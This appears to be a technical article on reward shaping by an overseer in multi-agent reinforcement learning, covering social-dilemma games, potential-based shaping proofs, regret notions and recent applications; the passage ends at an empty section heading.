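# Reward shaping by an overseer when the agents learn to respond

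## Games, learning agents and an overseer who changes the rewards

Reward shaping means adding rewards to those a task already gives, usually to make learning faster. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When several agents learn in the same environment, the task becomes a game, and the added rewards can also change which outcome the agents settle on. The overseer is the party that adds the rewards or penalties. Depending on the field, it is also called a planner, mediator, principal, leader or decision-maker. Economists study much the same activity under the name mechanism design. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) gives the police and the courts as a human example, since both give people a reason to cooperate that they would otherwise lack.

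An overseer's rewards are fairly easy to analyse when the agents treat them as fixed. But an overseer often adjusts the rewards after watching the agents, and an agent that notices this can start to take the next adjustment into account when it acts. The effect of a bonus or a fine then depends on how well the agents understand how the overseer sets it.

### Two games and their equilibria

In a matrix game, the simplest kind, all agents choose one action each at the same time, and their joint choice determines what each agent receives. Two matrix games are standard examples of a social dilemma, a game in which individual incentives or fears lead agents away from an outcome that is better for all. The tables use payoffs from Baumann and colleagues, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

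| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Catching a stag takes two hunters, but one hunter can catch a hare. Hunting stag therefore counts as cooperating and hunting hare as defecting.

A strategy is a probability for each action, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, state the condition as an inequality. In compact form it reads

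$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $\pi_i$. Here $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of all the other agents, and $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff.

If nobody randomises, a cell is an equilibrium when neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting moves from 3 to 4 if the other cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that abandons a joint stag hunt falls from 4 to 3, and an agent that abandons a joint hare hunt falls from 1 to 0, so both cells are equilibria. The cells in which one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare are not, because either agent would gain by switching to match the other.

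Baumann and colleagues sort such games by the reason for defecting. Greed is how much more an agent gets by defecting than by cooperating when its partner cooperates, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 − 4 = −1 in the Stag Hunt. Fear is the same difference when the partner defects, and it is 1 in both games. An agent therefore always has a reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has none in the Stag Hunt if it trusts its partner to cooperate.

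### States, repetition and discounting

Many games last longer than one choice. A stochastic game has states: the agents act jointly in the current state, collect rewards, and move to a next state with probabilities that depend on the state and on everyone's actions. Simulated soccer is an example. Because rewards now arrive over time, each agent needs a way to weigh early ones against late ones, and the usual way is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected value of

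$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game satisfies the same inequality as before, in every state, with these discounted sums in place of the single payoffs.

Repetition alone can add equilibria. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, where the state is the last round's pair of actions, and both use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. An agent that keeps to this strategy earns 3 every round, worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. If it always defects instead, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, worth $4+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $\gamma$ is at least 1/3, and the same condition makes it at least as good as defecting every other round. Patient agents can therefore sustain cooperation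 without an overseer. But permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one a pair of learners will find.

### What an overseer may want

Sometimes the overseer only wants the agents to learn faster. A soccer player is rewarded when someone scores, long after the passes that led to the goal, and learning from such late rewards is slow. Lu and colleagues proved that a shaping reward (a reward the overseer adds to the game's own rewards) leaves every Nash equilibrium in place if the overseer builds it in a certain way from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. Neither matrix game needs such shaping, because the rewards arrive at once, and in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma faster learning would only lead the agents to mutual defection sooner.

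In the Stag Hunt, the good outcome, where both agents hunt stag, is already an equilibrium. The overseer's problem is to get the agents there rather than to the equilibrium where both hunt hare. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) call this steering in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. The overseer may only need to promise an extra reward of 2 to any agent that hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns 4 rather than 3 if the partner hunts stag, and 2 rather than 1 if the partner hunts hare, so it is the better choice either way. Once both agents hunt stag, no extra reward is due, and the overseer can withdraw the offer without giving either agent a reason to change.

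The Prisoner's Dilemma needs more intervention because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-round game. Compensating betrayed cooperators doesn't help, since each agent still gains by defecting against a cooperator. An overseer that can pay but not fine must give each agent more than 1 in every round in which both cooperate. Zhang and colleagues cite the general result behind this contrast, Monderer and Tennenholtz's finding that with nonnegative payments, only Nash equilibria can be achieved without the overseer actually paying anything. Fines avoid this expense. If every defector is fined more than 1, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, and nobody pays anything while both cooperate. The fine has to stay in force, because without it defecting against a cooperator again earns 4 rather than 3.

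### How learning agents respond

A naive learner improves its own reward and treats everything else, including the other agents and the reward rule, as a static environment. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) gives the update as

$$\phi^i_{t+1} = \phi^i_t + \alpha \nabla_{\phi^i_t} R^i(\phi^i_t, \phi^{-i}_t).$$

The agent updates its parameters $\phi^i$ by taking a step in the direction that most increases its own reward, with the other agents' parameters $\phi^{-i}$ held fixed. The factor $\alpha$ controls the size of the step.

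For the two matrix games, that direction is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns $3q$ and defecting earns $4q + (1-q)$. The difference is −1 whatever $q$ is, so a naive learner always moves toward defection. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag earns $4q$ and hunting hare earns $3q + (1-q)$. The difference is $2q - 1$, so a naive learner moves toward stag only if its partner hunts stag more than half the time. If two learners both start below one half, each makes the other more likely to hunt hare.

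Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models as naive learners on repeated versions of these two tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the pairs ended in mutual defection, earning 1 per round. In the Stag Hunt, nine of ten training runs ended with both agents hunting hare. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that an agent may treat the others as part of its environment, as a naive learner does, while their behaviour is fixed, but not during a training run in which every agent is changing.

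No-regret learners are agents that meet a standard of performance, whatever method they use to meet it. Let $r_t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given what the others did and what the overseer was offering. After $T$ rounds the agent's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

the gap between the best single action in hindsight and the actions $a_t$ it took. The agent has no regret if this gap, divided by $T$, shrinks to zero or below. Zhang and colleagues count the overseer's payments in $r_t$, so an agent that keeps passing up a generous bonus builds up regret. One method that meets the standard is multiplicative weights: the agent keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of those that would have done well in the last round, and chooses at random in proportion to the weights.

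A farsighted agent gives up reward now in order to change the overseer's later rewards. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses pricing, among other cases. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and faces a price of 8, but the seller would permanently lower the price to 5 after one refusal. The myopic best response, the action that earns most in the current round, is to buy and gain 2. Refusing gains nothing now and 5 in every later round, which is worth more in total when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.4. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a continuous version of this trade-off. The agent loses an amount proportional to the square of its departure from the myopic best response, and benefits by pulling the overseer's estimate of its preferences away from the truth.

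An opponent shaper chooses its behaviour for its effect on how other agents learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) describes an early version, which maximises $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its value after the other agent's next naive learning step, rather than $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, its value at both agents' present parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a shaper by a different method and paired it with a naive learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the learner earned 0.10, but in the Stag Hunt both earned about 3.96. Whether shaping hurts its target therefore appears to depend on the game.

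### What regret leaves out

Regret compares actions within the history that actually happened, with each round's reward rule held fixed, so it leaves out any effect the agent had on that rule. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give a deliberately extreme example. If the agent's first action is a certain action $y$, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing. Over 100 rounds, an agent that opens with $y$ loses 99, but its regret is zero because every action would have led to the same loss within each round.

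They proposed policy regret instead, which compares the agent's total with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start and living with the reactions. When rewards depend on the whole sequence of actions so far, ordinary regret credits an alternative action $a$ with $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$ in round $t$. Policy regret credits it with $r_t(a,\dots,a)$:

$$P(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,\dots,a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

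For the agent that opened with $y$, this comes to 99.

Regret and policy regret can even conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that pays 1/2 for repeating the action of the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two equal actions, and 0 whenever the previous two actions differed. Sticking to one action earns 1/2 per round, which no sequence can beat in the long run. Yet its regret keeps growing, because in every round, with the past held fixed, a switch would have paid 1. The paper also finds that if two self-interested players both use no-regret algorithms whose choices barely depend on the last few rounds, low regret brings low policy regret.

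Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no algorithm guarantees low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory, where one early action can lower the rewards in all later rounds. If the environment remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the agent can hold each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and learn from the block's average, though it then learns more slowly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the idea to games where the agents see only part of the state, and *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) extends it by letting the comparison strategy vary from round to round.

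### Who moves first

Much of the theory treats the overseer as the leader in a Stackelberg game, where the leader commits first and the follower sees the commitment and responds. Haghtalab and colleagues mention a tax authority that sets its audit rules before the returns come in. Committing first can help the leader. In the Stag Hunt, if an agent visibly commits to stag, its partner gets 4 for choosing stag and 3 for choosing hare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to an action achieves nothing, but committing to a rule can help. If an agent binds itself to copy its partner's choice, the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Shaping rewards announced in advance are a rule of this kind.

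The overseer can pick the best rule only if it knows what the agents want, and often it doesn't. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which a planner infers the agents' preferences from their responses while adjusting the incentives. The overseer may then stop being the leader, because future rewards depend on how the agents behave now, and the agents have moved first with respect to those rewards. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) use a spam filter to illustrate that which side leads depends on who adapts faster. If the filter's owner retrains it every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a sensible spammer writes for the filter that will exist after retraining, which makes the spammer the leader.

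The overseer can keep part of its advantage by committing to a learning procedure. In the model of Güçlü and colleagues, it announces beforehand how it will turn observations into estimates and estimates into incentives. The agent then responds to the whole procedure, and its best response may include giving the overseer misleading observations.

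## Bonuses that leave every equilibrium unchanged

A bonus meant only to speed up learning can give an agent something new to aim at. If a soccer player earns a little each time it reaches the ball, it may do best by reaching the ball, backing away and reaching it again. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a way of building bonuses that rules this out for an agent learning alone. The overseer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state looks, and for each move from $s$ to a next state $s'$ it adds

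$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography over the states. The agent receives the discounted change in height as a reward, so it can't gain extra reward by going round in a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any strategy optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them.

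### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. With the usual discounting, the shaping rewards along the way add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice in this telescoping sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the overseer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agents' actions do not affect. In an endless game, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

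Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this sum to extend the result to games. When the other agents' strategies are fixed, agent $i$'s total is its original total minus $\Phi_i(s_0)$, whatever course the game takes. Averaging over chance events and randomised strategies leaves this difference the same, so the gap between any two of the agent's strategies does not change, and neither does its best response. If this holds for each agent, the shaped game has exactly the Nash equilibria of the original. The overseer can shape one agent or all of them, and can give each its own potential function, provided it uses the same $\gamma$ as the agents.

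### A coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a game with six states and two agents that share all rewards. Agent 1's first action takes the pair from the start, $s_1$, either to $s_2$ or to a safe state, $s_3$. In $s_2$ each agent picks $a$ or $b$. If their choices match, they move to $s_4$ and earn 10. Otherwise they move to $s_5$ and lose 10. From the safe state they move to $s_6$ and earn 9.

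They tried two potential functions, with $\gamma = 1$. The helpful one assigns 5 to $s_1$, 10 to $s_2$ and 15 to $s_4$, so it encourages matching. The misleading one assigns 15 to the mismatch state $s_5$ instead of $s_4$. All other states have potential 0. The table gives the shaping reward at each of the three steps. The third step ends the episode, where the potential is 0.

| Course of play | Game's own reward | Helpful potential | Misleading potential | Total with either |
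|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to $s_2$ and match | 10 | +5, +5, −15 | +5, −10, 0 | 5 |
| Go to $s_2$ and mismatch | −10 | +5, −10, 0 | +5, +5, −15 | −15 |
| Play safe | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 | 4 |

Each course of play earns 5 less, the potential of the start, so matching still earns 1 more than the safe route, and the safe route still earns 19 more than a mismatch. Matching on $a$ and matching on $b$ are both equilibria. Playing safe is also an equilibrium if the agents would choose at random in $s_2$, because going there would then earn 0 on average. A guaranteed mismatch is never an equilibrium, because agent 1 would earn more by playing safe.

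### The proof state by state

Lu and colleagues, whose article was under review when Devlin and Kudenko published, reached the same result by a different route. They work with the action value $Q_i(s,a)$, which is what agent $i$ can expect if the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and everyone follows the equilibrium strategies $\pi^*$ afterwards. In an equilibrium, no agent can raise its average $Q_i$ in any state by changing its own action probabilities there:

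$$\sum_a Q_i(s,a)\,\pi_i^*(s,a_i)\,\pi_{-i}^*(s,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_a Q_i(s,a)\,\pi_i(s,a_i)\,\pi_{-i}^*(s,a_{-i}).$$

We can subtract $\Phi_i(s)$ from both sides. The probabilities on each side add up to one, so the subtraction can move inside the sums, and the inequality also holds for $\hat Q_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \Phi_i(s)$.

It remains to show that $\hat Q_i$ is the action value of the same strategies in the shaped game. In the original game, an action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over where the agents may land:

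$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr].$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. Subtracting $\Phi_i(s)$, and both adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi_i(s')$ inside the brackets, gives

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)}_{F_i(s,s')} + \gamma\bigl(V_i(s')-\Phi_i(s')\bigr)\bigr].$$

This is the equation for an action value in a game whose rewards are $R_i + F_i$ and whose state values are $V_i - \Phi_i$. The strategies $\pi^*$ therefore have the action values $\hat Q_i$ in the shaped game, and by the inequality above they form an equilibrium there. The same argument shows that every equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original, because shaping the shaped game with $-\Phi_i$ restores the original.

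### What happens with any other bonus

Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added rewards depend only on the states before and after a move, but no potential function produces them, then "there may exist" transition probabilities and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. Their proof constructs such a game. Agent 1 can go from $s_1$ straight to $s_3$ or take a detour through $s_2$, and nobody else's actions matter. The amount by which the bonuses favour the detour is

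$$\Delta = F_1(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F_1(s_2,s_3) - F_1(s_1,s_3).$$

When $s_3$ is the end of the game, a potential-based bonus makes $\Delta$ zero. If $\Delta$ is positive, suppose the game's own reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Adding the bonuses then switches the agent's preference from the direct route to the detour. For example, a flat bonus of 1 for entering $s_2$ makes $\Delta = 1$. The direct route's reward is 0.5, and the bonus raises the detour's reward from 0 to 1.

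The converse is a warning about an overseer that doesn't know which game it is shaping. A bonus that doesn't fit the formula can still leave a particular game's equilibria unchanged. For example, paying 0.5 for each act of cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit the formula, but defecting still earns 4 rather than 3.5 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0.5 against a defector.

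### The equilibrium that learners reach

By the theorem, shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but it can still change which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on the coordination game for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Without shaping, the pairs learned to match 72% of the time. With the helpful potential, they learned to match every time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than the unshaped pairs ever became. With the misleading potential, they never learned to match and settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped pairs took 29,000 to settle.

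So the misleading potential did a lot of harm, but it couldn't make the agents settle on a mismatch. Another group did learn to mismatch, after receiving bonuses that no potential function produces: 5 for entering $s_1$, 10 for $s_2$ and 30 for $s_5$. With these bonuses, a mismatch earns 30, a match 20 and the safe route 9, not counting the 5 that every course of play collects.

Devlin and Kudenko point out that the theorem also doesn't cover whether the learners settle down, which depends on the learning algorithm. Garrido-Merchán describes Markov potential games, in which agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward converge to a Nash equilibrium. In these games, a single function of everyone's strategies tracks what each agent gains by switching alone. (This function is the "potential" in the name, and is different from the one used for shaping.) Games in which all agents receive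 the same reward are Markov potential games. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the gain from any single agent's switch, so a Markov potential game remains one after shaping.

### Shaping as a first guess

It may seem odd that rewards which cancel in the end can affect learning at all. The reason is that a learner receives them one at a time, before it has found out that they cancel. Wiewiora made this precise for Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it moves the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error

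$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner that starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards changes its estimates by the same amounts as one that starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives none, provided both go through the same experiences. Both learners' errors contain $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The shaped learner's error contains it because the overseer added it to the reward, and the other learner's because the potential is in its estimates for $s'$ and $s$. In the coordination game with the helpful potential, if $Q_0$ is zero and both learners move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ for the first time, the shaped learner's error is its bonus, 5. The other learner started with estimates of 5 in $s_1$ and 10 in $s_2$, so its error is 10 − 5, also 5.

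The two learners' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so the two will behave alike. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to any number of agents learning at the same time.

For a Q-learner, potential-based shaping amounts to an initial estimate of how good each state is. A learner on its own will eventually correct a bad estimate if it keeps exploring, so the error only delays it. In a game, the other agents adapt to its behaviour in the meantime, and the group may settle before it corrects the estimate. Devlin and Kudenko cite work by Wellman and Hu, who found that the joint behaviour of learning agents depends heavily on their initial beliefs.

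Wiewiora concluded that when the number of states is manageable, one may as well set the initial estimates and skip the bonuses. But if those estimates start below their true values, an agent looking for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find it even once. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended using each state's true value as its potential. Lu and colleagues show that in a game this makes the value of every later state zero, so the agent only has to look at its next reward. But an overseer that knew those values would already have solved the game. And if a game has several equilibria, a state can have a different value in each, so the overseer must also choose which equilibrium's values to use.

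### One shaped learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made this choice. They used the same payoffs as Baumann and colleagues, and agents that remember only the last round. Their Q-learners look for the best action in every state, including states that a pair of cooperators would rarely visit. Babes and colleagues therefore searched for strategies that are best responses to themselves after every possible last round, which is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Tit-for-tat fails this test because an agent whose partner has just defected would do better to cooperate than to retaliate. Three of the sixteen deterministic strategies with this memory pass. One always defects, and another, grim, cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the last round. The third, Pavlov, earns by far the most.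 It cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

The potentials are the values of the states when both agents play Pavlov. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring random exploration, a state in which the agents' last actions matched is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. After a mismatch, both defect once and then return to cooperation, so that state is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28$. Babes and colleagues relied on Wiewiora's result to use these values as one Q-learner's initial estimates, and paired it with an ordinary Q-learner whose estimates started at zero. In each of 1,000 runs, the pair played 40,000 rounds, and the researchers measured the average reward over the last 5,000.

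Shaping helped mostly in runs that would otherwise have gone badly. At the 25th percentile, the shaped learner earned 2.25 per round, against 1.51 for an ordinary learner in its place. The medians were almost equal, at 2.79 and 2.78, and in the better runs the shaped learner did slightly worse, with 2.81 against 2.92. Shaping therefore made cooperation more reliable without raising what a successful pair earned. The advantage disappeared if the partner learned too slowly, because the shaped learner then adapted to the partner first.

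Against a partner that always cooperates, shaped and unshaped learners both ended up defecting and earned about 3.97. The theorem predicts this, because a bonus that favours mutual cooperation still doesn't change the learner's best response to a fixed strategy.

### No new equilibria

Babes and colleagues could steer agents toward cooperation because repetition had already made it an equilibrium. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, a Pavlov player gains by defecting, since $5 + 0.9 \times 28 = 30.2$ is more than the 30 it would get by continuing to cooperate. They note that an agent then needs to remember two rounds for a mutually beneficial equilibrium of this kind to exist. With a memory of one round, the potentials would have no such equilibrium to steer agents toward.

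This limit is clearest in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which starts in one state and ends after one joint action. A potential function can therefore only add the same number to every cell of the payoff matrix. With $\Phi(s_0) = -2$, each agent gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, but still gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. In Garrido-Merchán's example of a bonus that does change the incentives, each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, but he stresses that it is the equilibrium of a different game.

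### Potentials that change during learning

A potential function written by hand is hard to get right in a large environment, and an overseer may want to revise it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is allowed if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there. The shaping reward becomes

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

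where $t$ and $t'$ are the arrival times. The sum telescopes as before, since the number added on arrival is again the number subtracted on departure, however the overseer came up with it.

The experiments used potentials that were drawn at random and never stabilised. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. In a version of the coordination game where the safe route pays 5, unshaped pairs learned to match in fewer than 10% of runs. Randomly shaped pairs matched more often, even when the potentials favoured the mismatch state, presumably because the noise made them explore more. None of them settled on a mismatch. When potentials keep changing, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the agents' initial estimates, because no estimate set in advance can include changes the overseer hasn't made yet.

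*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists human feedback and the agent's own value estimates among the permitted sources of such revisions. It adds that the guarantee applies to the shaped problem, not to any particular learning algorithm. When the learner is a neural network, changing the rewards shifts the targets it is trained on, and the theorem does not establish whether this helps or hurts learning, or by how much.

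### Recent systems that rely on the guarantee

Several recent systems use a pretrained model to choose the potential. In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of eleven simulated footballers that received a reward only when someone scored. They rendered the state of the match as an image and used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to measure how similar the image was to an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". This similarity was the potential. Every 50 epochs during the 300-epoch training run, a second model processed a replay and picked the next instruction from a prepared pool.

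In both the easy and hard versions of the task, the shaped teams ended with a higher win rate than teams trained by three standard methods, or by one of those methods with a hand-built potential based on World Cup data. Some of the comparison teams learned faster in the easy version, but in the hard version the strongest comparison teams stopped improving after about 15 million steps, with one player dribbling at the goal while the others drifted to the edge of the field. Ma and colleagues state that their bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria, give a proof in an appendix, and cite Devlin and Kudenko for potentials that vary over time. If the instruction changes only between matches, each match has a single potential and the ordinary sum applies.

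Their stated aim, however, is play that agrees with human common sense, and the theorem limits how bonuses can achieve it. Bonuses can help a team find sensible passing and positioning that the game already rewards, but they can't make such play optimal if the game rewards something else more. Teams trained with one fixed instruction developed distinct styles, and an instruction favouring attack led to many shots. Under the guarantee, those differences must come from the strategies each team happened to learn, since the equilibria were the same for all of them.

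*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials to work out which member of a team of simulated robots deserves credit. At each step Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, compares the camera views of two robots and judges which is contributing more. A statistical model turns these comparisons into a score for each robot, and the normalised score is that robot's potential. The trained teams succeeded in 52% of attempts at passing through a doorway, 68% at herding sheep and 46% at collecting balls, ahead of every rival method on each task. A pair of real robots, trained in a scanned copy of a room, got through the room's doorway in 16 of 25 attempts.

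Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the scores approach the model's underlying judgment of who contributes, which may or may not be correct. To support the claim that the equilibria stay unchanged, they cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that assumes a fixed set of agents. The robots in Wang and colleagues' study drop out when their batteries run down and return later, so the guarantee carries over only if each robot's bonuses still cancel across the gap. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model for scores directly and using those as potentials. The bonuses in this variant have the same form, so the invariance argument applies equally, but the variant learned less well and its performance fluctuated widely. The difference came from the quality of the potential, which the theorem does not address.

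Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, prove an invariance result for a different kind of shaping and cite the 2011 theorem only as background. They replace the game's reward with a learned one that should rank all courses of play in the same order. If the other agents' strategies are fixed and the game's transitions involve no chance, an agent that can reach the top-ranked course under one reward reaches it under the other, so its best responses and the equilibria stay the same. In grid worlds where agents must find their way past one another, the learned reward reduced the experience needed for training, including when there were more agents or rarer rewards. With too little exploration, though, the agents' mistakes and the reward model's errors reinforced each other, and the agents fell into repetitive cycles.

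That proof holds only for games without chance. Suppose three courses of play are worth 0, 1 and 3 under the game's reward, and 0, 2 and 3 under the learned one. The order is the same, but an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 in both cases, which is better than the middle course under the game's reward and worse under the learned one. Other agents that randomise create such gambles even when the environment doesn't. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it subtracts the same amount from the value of every course of play, which preserves the differences between them as well as their order. A learned ranking also has to be right about every pair of courses, which training on a sample can't ensure, so Abboud and Gal describe their theorem as the motivation for the method's design.

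## Where the invariance guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the shaping rewards cancelling exactly. When an agent leaves a state, it must give back what it received for entering, at the right discount. If some part doesn't cancel, the agent's total reward includes a leftover that depends on its behaviour, so the overseer has changed the game. This can happen when the overseer uses the wrong discount factor, when an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, or when the potential depends on actions as well as states. It can also happen when the overseer revises the potentials in response to behaviour, although that matters only to agents that look beyond the current episode.

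### A mismatched discount factor

An overseer may not know how heavily the agents discount, or it may simply pay the difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. If the agents discount by $\gamma$ and the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards then add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

The second term rewards agents for staying in high-potential states. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each step in a state with potential 10 adds 0.5 to the reward before discounting.

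The agent gains the bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Under the correct formula, staying in a state with potential 10 earns $0.95 \times 10 - 10 = -0.5$ per step, which offsets the benefit of delaying that loss. With a factor of 1, staying earns 0, so an agent that discounts the future gains by delaying. Suppose the agent is already in this state and can finish the task at any time for a reward of 5. Without shaping, it should finish at once. With the mismatched bonus, finishing now earns 5 − 10 = −5, finishing one step later is worth −4.75, and never finishing is worth 0, so the agent does best by never finishing. If the overseer's factor is lower than the agents', the mismatch adds a net penalty that drives them away from promising states. When agents discount at different rates, each one needs its own factor.

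Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, knowingly broke the assumption that the shaping and the learners use the same discount factor. They trained up to eight simulated agents to carry items through a factory with 25 machines, and in most experiments they used a factor of 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for the learners. They judged the practical impact negligible, "at least in our case", and added that learners built on deep neural networks have no proven guarantee of optimality anyway.

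The case from Ritz and colleagues, however, is weak evidence about shaping in general, because they dropped the game's own rewards and used potential differences as the whole reward. The potential was a running score. In one version it rose by 1 for each finished task and fell by 0.1 for each step and 0.4 for each collision. With a discount factor of 1, the difference between two scores is the points from the latest step, so the agents had an ordinary reward function, and there was no other game whose equilibria the shaping could preserve. Ritz and colleagues base their judgment on a scenario in which the two discount factors matched and each episode ended in a state with potential zero. Taken literally, this setup is a poor test of whether the mismatch matters, because the potential differences cancel and every complete episode earns the same total reward.

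### Potential that remains when an episode ends

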